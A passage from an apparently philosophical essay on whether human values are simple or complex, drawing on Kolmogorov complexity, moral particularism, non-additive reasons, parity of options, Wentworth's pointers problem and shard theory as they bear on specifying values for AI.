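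Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives answers where the intuitions gave none. The change can be drastic, since a person who valued honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only for its effects and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Utilitarians also have to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so Ngo thinks the theory appeals to those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

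Milder cases are more common. Concern for oneself and one's neighbours grows into concern for a much wider circle. Separate complaints about damage to nature turn into environmentalism, and a child who wants to win games becomes an adult who wants large achievements. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to five sources, including care for those who might suffer harm. Many Westerners have come to treat the other four as means of preventing harm, and they condemn harmless violations, such as consensually eating the dead, much less often than other people do.

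On Ngo's account, an agent that has brought all but one of its values under a single principle is tempted to drop the last one, because it takes up a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity. A person who began with many attachments could therefore end with a single cause. That person's values would then be simple partly because something had been lost, which is what a pluralist would say about hedonists.

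The essay *Future-proof ethics* recommends systematization as a policy, which means applying a few fundamental principles consistently instead of handling each decision with its own intuition. It presents this approach as the most credible candidate for an ethics that would still seem right after further moral progress. It also describes the resulting views as uncomfortable and does not fully endorse them.

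The LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis objected in the comments that an agent has no motive to systematize its values. If it values X, Y and Z and notices that a simpler value W would generate all three, it has no reason to replace them with W. It may use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it will keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Humans do sometimes move from "I like Bob and Alice" to "I like people", which Ruthenis attributed to their reasoning in general terms so often that they forget which value was the original. He added that a preference for simplicity strong enough to override other values would be dangerous, because the simplest option is to have no values.

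Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to check anything against. Two rules, such as "don't lie" and "don't betray a friend", can conflict, and neither includes a way to decide between them. What counts as lying is often unclear too. Agents who want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations therefore have a reason to look for something more general. Finding it may change how they understand the original rules, much as Darwin changed what people meant when they said an organism was well fitted to its surroundings.

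This is a good answer to the charge that systematization has no motive, but it doesn't show that the result will be simpler. Another commenter observed that a person can resolve a clash between values by adding an exception, such as that loyalty takes priority over honesty in a certain kind of situation. Skills seem to develop this way. Expert chess players end up with finer-grained rules and more exceptions than they learned as beginners. Someone replied that chess has a correct systematization because all the exceptions serve the goal of winning. Whether morality has anything comparable is the point in dispute, so reflection could lengthen a description of someone's values as easily as shorten it.

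Some commenters also doubt that people who report having one value really do. One suspected that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another compared a declared moral system to a map of the person's values, and predicted that people who follow the map where it is wrong will feel bad afterwards. A third thought utilitarianism was less like relativity than like a very simple theory of physics that wrongly predicts everyone is about to dissolve into chaos.

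In the same discussion, Dai offered unflattering explanations of the urge to simplify. People may simplify because explicit reasoning can't handle anything more complicated, because moral philosophers gain status from elegant theories, because simple values are easier to display to others, or because they apply to values a preference for simplicity that works well for beliefs. Someone else cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that educated Westerners insist most strongly on justifying every moral judgment by pointing to harm. If this habit comes from schooling, where reflection ends depends on who is reflecting. Ngo himself says that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food.

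Systematization might also finish without refuting the complexity thesis. Ngo uses "simple" to mean simple to represent with the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world, which corresponds to K(value | world-model). "Maximise human flourishing" could be simple in this sense for a mind with a rich concept of flourishing, but still require a very long Python program.

### What the counting argument leaves out

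One commenter on Dai's post argued that we should not even start by assuming that value is simple. Very few of the goals an agent could have are simple, and an agent would pursue one of them only if something had put that goal cleanly in control. Humans, the commenter wrote, are not built that way and have "accidental complexity in every joint". If all the data in a brain amounted to a short rule, it would be like the air in a room gathering in one corner on a regular grid.

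Dai asked why all that complexity should be relevant. The curses that someone with Tourette's syndrome utters, or exactly how easily people become addicted to gambling, reflect complicated facts about brains, but few people would count them among their values. The commenter answered that decisions happen in brains, so anyone who expects a simple summary of them needs strong evidence. Another participant asked why simplicity should be rare, given how much of mathematics is simple.

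The counting argument for incompressibility is a precise form of the commenter's intuition, since there are too few short programs to produce every longer string. For example, only 255 programs have seven bits or fewer, so fewer than a quarter of the 1,024 ten-bit strings can be shortened by three bits or more.

To get from there to human value, one has to add the premise that value is as likely to be any one string of its length as any other. For something that a process produced, the complexity depends instead on what went into the process. If a program of d bits produces a string x with the help of r random bits, then

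K(x) ≤ d + r + c

where c is a small overhead, because anybody can specify x by giving the program and the random bits. When r is zero and the program is short, the output is simple, as with the digits of pi.

Evolution had an enormous random input from mutations, droughts and chance meetings, so this upper limit is far too high to show that value is simple. The real complexity depends on how many of those accidents affected what people would endorse. Some processes erase nearly all the effects of such accidents. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position carries no information about where it started. The air in the room is an ambiguous analogy because recording the position of each molecule would take a vast number of bits, but a few numbers for temperature, pressure and composition are enough for most purposes. Dai's question about relevance amounts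 to asking whether human value is more like the positions or the temperature.

Defenders of complexity therefore need evidence of features of our values that survive reflection. A long series of choices would help if people still made them in a particular way after reflection and the later answers couldn't be predicted from the earlier ones. Each yes-or-no choice that was equally likely to go either way, given the earlier answers, would add about one bit. Disagreement between people would help much less, because even if all eight billion humans reached different values after reflection, 33 bits would be enough to tell those values apart.

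Defenders of simplicity need to show more than that reflection could remove the accidental parts of our values. They could show that people from different backgrounds do arrive at the same short principle when they reflect. Otherwise, they need a principle that people still accept after hearing what a powerful agent would do with it. Hedonists have offered a principle since Bentham, but most people still reject it when they hear that such an agent would set brains to maximum happiness.

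## The view that one value can have a complicated definition or rule of application

A theory can recognise only one value and still need a very long description. Hedonism, for example, relies on a measure of pleasantness that nobody has written out. The description may be long because the value itself has a long definition, as pleasantness may, or because the theory needs a long rule for combining the many features of a situation into one verdict.

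### What counts as worthwhile happiness

Yudkowsky illustrates intrinsic complexity mainly with one value, "worthwhile happiness". In an imaginary conversation on Arbital, a programmer tries to explain the phrase to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that run Q-learning, a simple method of learning from numerical rewards, and giving them all high rewards. After the programmer explains further and supplies several sets of labelled examples, the AI suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a human in a holodeck, the *Star Trek* room that simulates whole surroundings. The programmer then says it is important to believe what is true and to have relationships with real people instead of hallucinated ones. The AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one to be happy about.

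The AI keeps asking because the earlier answers do not imply the later ones. Someone who knows that happiness requires a human brain can't infer that simulated friends don't count. Each answer therefore makes the definition longer.

Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still convey the right intuition. One weakness is that the corrections in the dialogue would fit in a paragraph, so the argument depends on there being a great many more. In support, he says that hand-coding worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard as hand-coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he regards as impossible. "Cat" is a single concept, and a person can describe a cat in a sentence, but "furry, with pointed ears" doesn't specify which grids of coloured dots a program should accept. The comparison shows that one concept can need a very long definition, but not that worthwhile happiness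 is such a concept.

A pluralist might object that the programmer has smuggled in other values, since Frankena lists truth and friendship separately. This is true of the later corrections but not of the first, which distinguishes a happy creature from a program with a large number in its memory. Moving friendship to a separate entry also doesn't shorten the full specification, because somebody still has to say which relationships are good.

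The philosopher Ruth Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) discusses two real programs that ran into a mundane version of the problem. Amazon wanted a program to find the best job applicants and had it look for people who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, and the program marked down applications that mentioned, for example, captaining a women's chess club. The other program was meant to find the sickest patients, so that early treatment could reduce later costs. Its designers used predicted spending as the measure of sickness. Black patients tended not to get the same care unless they were much sicker, so the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked out.

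Chang concludes that no stand-in described in non-evaluative terms, such as "resembles past employees" or "will cost a lot", can match an evaluative aim across a wide range of circumstances. The failure of two crude measures is weak evidence for such a general claim. She also says that different circumstances call for different stand-ins, related to each other in different ways. If so, a description of "the best candidate" in non-evaluative terms might still exist, but it would have to list the circumstances and what to look for in each.

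### Whether a set of rules could capture virtue

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that the corrections would never end. He began with the virtue of kindness, supposing it to be proper attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact about a plan is that somebody has a right to what it provides, even though it will upset somebody else. A person who only spared people's feelings would get such cases wrong, so a genuinely kind person must also be sensitive to rights. The argument extends to all the other virtues, because considerations of any sort can arise in the same situation. McDowell concluded that the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity to what situations require.

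On this view, what a virtuous person knows is in a sense a single thing, but McDowell thought it quite implausible that anybody could write it down as a code. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong even to the person who wrote them, without that person having changed their mind. Ranking concerns wouldn't help either. Somebody who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters in that situation, and nobody could list in advance which fact will matter in every predicament.

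McDowell expected the objection that a person who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. He replied with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" reaches 1000 and continues 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the normal rule and a deviant one. Repeating the instruction may not help, because the pupil can understand the words in the deviant way too. According to McDowell, people go on in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, in arithmetic as well as in ethics. The lack of a formula is therefore no reason to think that moral judgments are inconsistent.

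He added that any attempt to put a conception of how to live into words will consist of rough generalisations and examples, followed by an "and so on" for a hearer who has already caught on. The literal-minded reader in the complexity thesis can't use that "and so on".

"Uncodifiable" could mean that no code exists or only that nobody could write one. A brain is a finite physical object, so if a computer could in principle simulate it, some finite program would reproduce every verdict its owner would give. McDowell denied that there is a principle from which somebody could deduce what the virtuous person sees, not that people's behaviour has physiological causes. A simulated brain is not that kind of principle. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, his argument therefore supports an extremely long description, but not an infinite one.

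### The reply from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there is a pattern. They were opposing moral particularism, the view that morality is not a matter of principles. McDowell's work inspired many particularists, though he doesn't tend to call himself one.

They begin with how descriptive facts shape moral judgments. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we think it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to thinking it wrong.

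Some particularists hold that wrong actions have nothing descriptive in common. Tsu (2012) examines this thesis, called shapelessness, in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. Its model is Wittgenstein's account of the word "game". Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3, but no one feature is common to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that the games do have something in common, namely having F1 or F2 or F3.

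This would show little if it only meant that one can always join descriptions with "or", so they add an argument about learning. People hear the word "game" applied to a limited number of cases and then apply it correctly to new ones. The best explanation, they argue, is that learners have picked up on something the cases share, though it might be enormously complex and the learners might be unable to say what it is. The same would be true of the word "wrong".

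Tsu cites an objection to this from the philosopher Jay Garfield. Human minds are limited, so people could learn a shared feature only if it were short and clear. But then somebody would surely have stated it by now, and nobody has produced a convincing formula even for "game". McDowell had raised a related difficulty. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears a little about why, and can then handle new ones. If the pupil does this by extracting a universal formula from so little teaching, the extraction is at least as hard to explain as the ability it was supposed to explain. McDowell preferred to say that, given a common human nature, the teaching changes which situations seem alike to the pupil.

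Ten thousand corrections of the form "yes, that was wrong" or "no, it wasn't" carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. If the pattern behind a person's moral judgments is much longer than that, most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as the person's nature or the rest of their experience. Garfield is right that the part people learn from moral teaching can't be enormous. But the whole pattern could still be enormous if somebody had to write it out for a computer that shares none of the background. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, K(value) could be large even if K(value | humans) is small.

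Learners might also do without a formula. They could remember some typical cases and judge new ones by how closely they resemble those. A program could do the same, and its length would be that of the stored cases plus that of the measure of resemblance. Most of the complexity might be in the measure, because people find situations alike in ways that are hard to spell out.

If a pattern exists but takes a million pages to write down, neither side is entirely right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right that moral words follow descriptive facts, but they would not have a principle. Most philosophers in this debate accept that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so a complete table of situations and verdicts would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides generally agree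 such a table would not be a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. Particularists would have to give up shapelessness. They could keep the more cautious view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, that there may be some principles but good moral judgment doesn't depend on having them.

The complexity thesis is comfortable with this outcome, because a million-page pattern is a long description.

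### How considerations combine

Someone who had defined every feature of a situation that could matter would still need a rule for combining them. The simplest rule gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. It can handle more than one might expect. In the promise example, if breaking a promise counts for −5, saving a life for +20 and losing several lives for −60, the running totals are −5, +15 and −45, so the verdict changes twice while the weights stay the same.

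An additive rule fails when the weight of one feature depends on which others are present. According to holism about reasons, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy and others have defended, this can happen to any reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason against making it, or no reason at all. If being funny improves a remark by 3 at a dinner and worsens it by 5 at a funeral, no fixed weight for "funny" fits both occasions. Giving "funeral" its own weight doesn't help, because that lowers the scores of funny and solemn remarks by the same amount. Q Home also appeals to context, but to defend the idea of a single value.

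G. E. Moore had made a similar claim about goods in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is the appreciation of beauty. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does consciousness by itself, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. If the object and the consciousness are worth 1 each and the whole is worth 10, the other 8 comes from their combination.

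The difference can also be negative. Suppose one person's suffering is worth −10 and another person's pleasure is worth +3, for a sum of −7. If the second person is enjoying the first one's suffering, Moore would count that cruelty as a great evil in itself, so the whole might be worth −15, which is worse than the suffering alone.

In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan used the point to criticize a common method of argument. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels, for example, imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who means to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this inference assumes that a factor which makes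 no difference in one case makes none in any other, and that people who assume this usually take for granted that each factor's contribution is added to the others.

Self-defence shows how the assumption can fail. Pushing a harmless stranger into a pit is much worse than failing to warn him about it. If the man is trying to murder you, pushing him in and failing to warn him both seem permissible. Wrongness might work like this:

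wrongness = harm × (3 for doing, 1 for allowing) × (0 in self-defence, 1 otherwise)

If the harm is 10, the push scores 30 and the silence scores 10 for the stranger, but both score 0 for the murderer. Someone who looked only at the murderer's case would conclude that the difference between doing and allowing harm never matters.

McDowell's account of courage also conflicts with simple addition. Danger is normally a reason to run away, but he held that when courage requires somebody to stay, the danger gives them no reason to leave, because the requirement has silenced that reason rather than outweighed it. An additive rule would often recommend the same act, so this case is harder to detect from behaviour. The difference is in the person's motivation, since on McDowell's view somebody who has to overcome a strong urge to run has self-control but not courage.

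### How much longer a non-additive rule can be

Suppose a situation has n factors, each either present or absent. An additive rule needs n weights. If every pair of factors can also have a joint effect, as Moore's object and consciousness do, the rule needs another n(n − 1)/2 numbers. With no restriction, each of the 2^n combinations of factors may have its own value.

| Factors | Additive rule | With joint effects of pairs | Unrestricted rule |
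|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,824 |

A table that gives a verdict of right or wrong for every combination of 10 factors, each present or absent, takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. For 30 factors, the table takes about 134 megabytes. An additive rule for yes-or-no verdicts on 10 factors never needs more than 100 bits, whatever its weights. So a modest number of factors could make the description of value enormous, even if they all bear on a single value, such as how well somebody's life goes.

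The number of combinations also makes it hard to check a rule. Chang points out that engineers often adjust the weights in a program until its results look acceptable on a small sample of cases, and then trust the weights elsewhere. With 10 factors and 30 test cases, at least 994 combinations remain untested, and the program's results for them depend on the assumption that the weights can be added together.

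A non-additive rule can still be short. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Whether flicking one switch turns the light on or off depends on the position of the other, so no pair of weights can reproduce the rule. With 10 switches, the full table has 1,024 entries, but a single sentence generates all of them: the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. The formula for wrongness above is also non-additive and fits on one line.

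Moore's and Kagan's cases are good evidence that considerations interact, and they rule out the shortest kind of combination rule. To show that the rule is long, a defender of complexity needs interactions that nobody could predict from a few general formulas. Funny remarks at funerals don't obviously qualify, since "don't make light of other people's grief" covers many of them. McDowell's claim that every code eventually goes wrong would be stronger evidence, if true, because it implies that the exceptions follow no pattern anyone can state.

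### Options that are on a par

Each rule so far gives every option a single score. Chang argues that value doesn't always work like this. She thinks two comparable options can be on a par, whereas people usually assume that the first must be better than, worse than, or equal to the second.

Her argument uses small improvements. Suppose that you can give money to Oxfam or to the Against Malaria Foundation, and neither gift seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better version of one would have to be better than the other. But adding a hundred mosquito nets to the second gift may still not make it better than the first. In that case the original gifts were not equally good. Numerical scores can't represent this, because if neither gift has a higher score, the scores are equal, and any increase in one makes it higher than the other.

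Chang argues that the donor's difficulty need not come from not knowing which gift is better, because some comparisons stay hard when there is nothing left to find out. Somebody tasting two very different teas can judge that neither tastes better to them right now, and that making one slightly tastier wouldn't make it the better one. Chang also rejects the explanation that "better" is vague, because it is always acceptable to settle a merely vague case arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin, but nobody should choose a child's foster home that way. This second argument is less convincing, because tossing a coin could seem disrespectful to the child even if the two homes were exactly equal.

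Chang describes options on a par as very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, with each better in some respects. In her main example, a program compares two job candidates: Arun, who is highly productive, and Bing, who is a creative team player. Suppose Arun scores 8 for productivity and 4 for creativity, and Bing the reverse. Suppose also that a rule allows any weight for productivity from 40 to 60 per cent, rather than one exact weight, and gives the rest to creativity. It counts one candidate as better only if they win under every permitted weight. Neither candidate is better by this rule. If Arun's productivity rises to 8.2, he is better than he was, but he still loses to Bing under some weights.

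Replacing exact weights with ranges reproduces the pattern of small improvements, and Chang mentions intervals of weights as one way to build such a program. This adds very little text, since a range takes two numbers where an exact weight takes one. Parity is therefore a serious problem for a single scale of value, but it does not by itself make value much more complex.

Other researchers reject the common scale more completely. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, consider two applicants for an academic job. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. They claim that there is no general "academic quality" by which to weigh 22 more citation points against 3 more teaching points, so selectors who consider only these two scores must choose on the basis of either research or teaching. They admit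 that it is hard to prove that a common scale doesn't exist, and argue instead that its absence would make various puzzling facts about human choice less surprising. Their claim seems too strong for this case. A committee that preferred the better researcher would presumably change its mind if the gap in research shrank to almost nothing and the other candidate taught far better. This suggests at least a rough trade-off, which Chang's view allows.

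Chang's account of how people respond to hard choices makes a description of their values longer still. Suppose a hiring committee choosing between Arun and Bing commits itself to productivity. On her view, the commitment gives productivity an importance for that firm that it lacked before, rather than revealing a weight it already had, and this changes later comparisons. A description of the firm's values would then need a new entry for each commitment that the earlier ones didn't settle. Chang holds that even a perfect prediction of what the committee would commit to cannot replace the actual commitment, so nobody could write those entries in advance. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to specify an AI's values completely before switching it on. But this conclusion depends on her claim that people can create value by an act of will. If the committee is only forming a new preference,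 a good enough prediction of that preference might serve just as well.

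## The view that the complexity lies in beliefs, learning and circumstances

A description of someone's values may be long even if what they want is simple, because it also has to explain the world they live in. Several accounts therefore place most of the complexity in people's beliefs, what they learn during their lives, or the circumstances in which they choose, rather than in the values themselves.

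### Separating values from knowledge of the world

Let V be a complete specification of a person's values and W their world-model. Then

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c

We can specify the values to a reader who knows nothing by first specifying the world-model and then stating the values in its terms. The right-hand side is the length of this two-part specification, with c accounting for the few lines of code that pass the result of the first part to the second. The shortest specification of the values can't be longer than this one.

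Suppose Anna's neighbour agrees to "protect Anna's garden" while she is away. The instruction can be just 21 characters long because the neighbour already knows who Anna is, where her fence runs, and how a hedge differs from a weed. A program that knows only the positions of particles would need a far longer instruction. A list of the garden's atoms wouldn't work, because those atoms change as water runs through the soil and the plants take carbon from the air. The instruction would have to define a plant, a boundary, and the difference between pruning a rose and wrecking it. Here K(W) is enormous and K(V|W) seems tiny.

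However, the inequality gives only an upper limit. The neighbour's world-model also contains bus timetables and the plots of films, which have nothing to do with the garden. An agent that knew everything in every library might still want only as much diamond as possible, so K(V) would be small even though K(W) was vast. The complexity lies in beliefs only if K(V) is large and K(V|W) is small, so that the world-model supplies most of the information.

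The second term can also be small merely because the world-model, W, already describes Anna's values. The neighbour probably knows that she leaves the nettles for the butterflies and doesn't mind children picking raspberries. If W includes facts like these, "do what Anna would want" is a short instruction. A fairer test would allow W to include plants, fences and people but not anybody's preferences. The instruction might then need a long appendix on what Anna counts as damage.

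Beliefs can also multiply the things people want. A father who cares about his daughter's health may want a vaccine, a quiet street and a working smoke alarm. The list grows as he learns more about health, but a reader who knew the same facts could derive all of it from that one value. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that our "seemingly complex values" have some kind of generative structure. He asks how an AI could predict most of a person's values from a small sample, given that people care about much more than their actions can show. Deriving wants from beliefs shortens the list of things people want as means, but it doesn't shorten the list of things they want even when those bring about nothing else, as Ross thought was true of knowledge.

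### Why the world-model has to be the person's own

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values are about latent variables, which are things the mind infers rather than observes. Eyes register light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although they will never find out. They want the missing person to actually be happy, so a false report wouldn't satisfy them. But they don't care directly about molecules, even though the arrangement of molecules determines whether that person is happy.

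Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures of other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

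He models a human as a simple mathematical agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where X stands for the variables in its world-model and u measures how good each combination of them is. The agent's behaviour depends only on its estimate of u(X), which may be far from the truth. Its behaviour also gives no information about how it values variables that its choices never affect. A person may care about the happiness of strangers on another continent, but if nothing they do affects those strangers, their choices won't show it.

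Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's world-model corresponds to the variables in a person's head. Some variables may not correspond to anything. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. Wentworth considers this problem harder than the part of the task that concerns values.

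In terms of the inequality, K(V|W) may be small when W is the person's own world-model and large for any other. If H is the human's world-model and A is an AI's, then

K(V|A) ≤ K(H|A) + K(V|H) + c

The first term on the right is how much explanation the AI needs to understand human concepts. An AI could have an excellent model of particle physics and still need a very long explanation of what a garden is.

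The ghost example suggests that the last term may also be larger than it looks. On learning that there are no ghosts, one person might stop caring about them, while another might care more about carrying out the wishes of the dead. The new fact doesn't determine which reaction is right for which person. To remain usable when beliefs change, a specification of values must therefore include something about how the person would adapt, and the old world-model may not supply it. Wentworth took the problem's name from posts by Abram Demski, who replied that no outsider should impose a general method of translation. He thought an AI should learn which ways of handling such discoveries people endorse, since people have plenty of practice at revising their concepts.

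### Whether different minds share concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds tend to settle on similar concepts because the world contains patterns that are useful to any mind trying to predict it. Wentworth gives trees as an example. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern and benefit from a concept for it.

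The way children learn words gives this view some support. A child may see only a few dogs before using the word "dog" correctly, although those examples fit an astronomical number of possible categories. The child must already have been grouping things in much the same way as adults do. This is evidence that humans, who have similar brains and senses, share concepts. It is weaker evidence that aliens or AI systems would share them.

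If the hypothesis is true, K(H|A) is small for the concepts that matter, and K(V|A) is not much larger than K(V|H). But K(V|H) may still be large, just as a contract between two people who speak the same language may run to 300 pages.

Trees are also a more favourable case than cruelty or fairness. The concepts "cruel" and "fair" help to predict events mainly where people react to cruelty and unfairness, so a mind would need to study humans closely before it had much use for those concepts. If McDowell is right that no formula captures what a virtuous person sees, an observer who looked only for patterns in physical events might never apply the concepts to the same cases as that person does.

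An AI and a person can use the same word for different concepts. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one commenter suggested that an advanced AI could find the right concepts just by understanding English sentences. Another replied that an AI might have a deep and very efficient concept of a fusion power generator that leaves out most practical details, whereas a person asking for a generator would assume it included safety features. Wentworth added that understanding a request is not enough, because the AI also has to be motivated to do what the person meant.

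### Why genes can't spell out learned concepts

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in a series of essays in 2022, tries to explain where the detail in people's values comes from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. Suppose someone tells a joke and their friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke or to spend time with the friend. After many such events, the person develops a lasting tendency to seek out and please their friends.

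In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argues that genes could not have specified such a value directly. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer expects the AI to develop a concept of a tree during training, but can't know in advance which parts of the network will encode it. So the engineer can't write code beforehand that reads the number of trees out of the network.

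The genome has much the same problem with death. Turner thinks that the human world-model is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that the cortex probably starts out random in its fine detail. If so, the concept of death forms during a person's life, in neurons that nobody could have predicted. To build in a fear of death, the genome would need to specify a circuit that fires when the person thinks about death, but it couldn't specify which neurons the circuit should respond to. Turner draws the same conclusion about circuits for detecting thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, or of somebody's higher status.

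Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places, so the genome could build a crude detector of cute faces, connect it to the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina, and have it trigger a reward. Turner infers that the inborn machinery is relatively simple and that people's more abstract values grow out of it through learning.

One possible reply is that learned concepts always form in the same relative positions. The brain might first learn to detect edges, then shapes, then people, with each stage in a predictable place. Turner answers that the functional areas of the brain develop very differently in people born blind. A circuit that found the concept of a person by its usual position would miss it in someone born blind, yet people born blind care about others.

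Turner originally gave about a 4 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised this to 8 per cent after a conversation with Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of old research that traced chicks' pecking, an apparent instinct, to movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because researchers had found a way of training artificial networks, called gradient routing, that seems to confine what a network learns to roughly chosen regions, and genes might do something similar.

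One critic of the essay argued that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, which older circuits already control. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, so the genome may have access to the idea without encoding where to find it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

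The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory more broadly in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He argued that the genome builds a heart or a retina without scanning a finished one, so it shouldn't need to scan a finished brain to build values. Pope and Turner replied that their argument concerned how a fixed circuit could connect to concepts that a brain learns later, a problem that doesn't arise for hearts. They also expected genes to explain about half of the variation in people's values.

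Heritability measures how far differences in genes account for differences between people, so it doesn't show how much of the description comes from genes. Every human might share a very long inborn specification, which would contribute nothing to heritability because it doesn't vary. A few genes for, say, anxiety might account for much of the variation while adding hardly anything to the description's length.

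### How much of the detail comes from experience

One participant in the debate over Miller's essay argued that most of the brain must come from learning because the genome has only about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes. Steven Byrnes roughly estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit each, they would hold more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome. Another participant objected that a short program can have a long output, so the genome could determine far more than 750 megabytes of brain structure, as long as the structure's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) was below 750 megabytes.

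Both points still allow for many inborn values, since 750 megabytes would hold hundreds of long books. Turner's argument is better than the argument from capacity because it concerns access to concepts and applies whatever the size of the genome.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, gives a more direct reason to expect a lot of learned detail. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he could list 5,000 other things. There are not 5,000 genes for liking them. Genes probably affect his sense of taste and his appreciation of scenery, and his experiences account for the rest. He would like the river a bit more if his first kiss had been beside it. He guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines to describe and an adult's desires millions or billions. Elsewhere he put the inborn part at dozens to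 hundreds of lines, so these figures should be given little weight.

He also says that shard theorists use "values" for what he would call "desires". Affection for a particular river may be a learned way of getting something more basic, such as beauty or happy memories. If so, most of the billions of lines would describe what happens to satisfy a person rather than what they value for its own sake.

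*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) places still more weight on learning. It proposes that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which people acquire mostly through language and which then become tied to behaviour partly through reward. Its author calls the paper speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. On this account, much of the complexity would be in a culture's books and conversations. A short description of one member's values would be enough for a reader who had absorbed the culture, but other readers would need to learn the culture too.

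Learned detail is not always complex in Kolmogorov's sense. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, yet by his estimate its judgments of chess positions contain millions of bits. Because AlphaZero learned only from its own games, someone could in principle regenerate those judgments from the rules of chess, the learning program and the random numbers it used. If a short formula produced the random numbers, the judgments' Kolmogorov complexity would be quite low. People, by contrast, learn from experience of the outside world, which no known short program generates.

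Some of that outside information is much the same for everyone. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that the genome can leave out anything that every child is sure to encounter. It does not need to contain a full theory of space and causation, because every child grows up among objects that fall and collide. Similar regularities may shape values, since every child also depends on other people and competes with some of them. Other experiences, such as a first kiss by a river, are particular to one person, and somebody could learn their effects only by looking at that person's life.

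### Why inborn social drives still need specifying

Byrnes used AlphaZero mainly to argue that the inborn part of human values could be short and still determine what all the learned detail is like. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward barely changes the program's length but produces a player that tries to lose. Byrnes was arguing with a commenter who attributed at least 90 per cent of the complexity of his own values to data rather than genes. Even if that share is right, a newborn with a different reward system might grow up with wildly different values from the same experiences.

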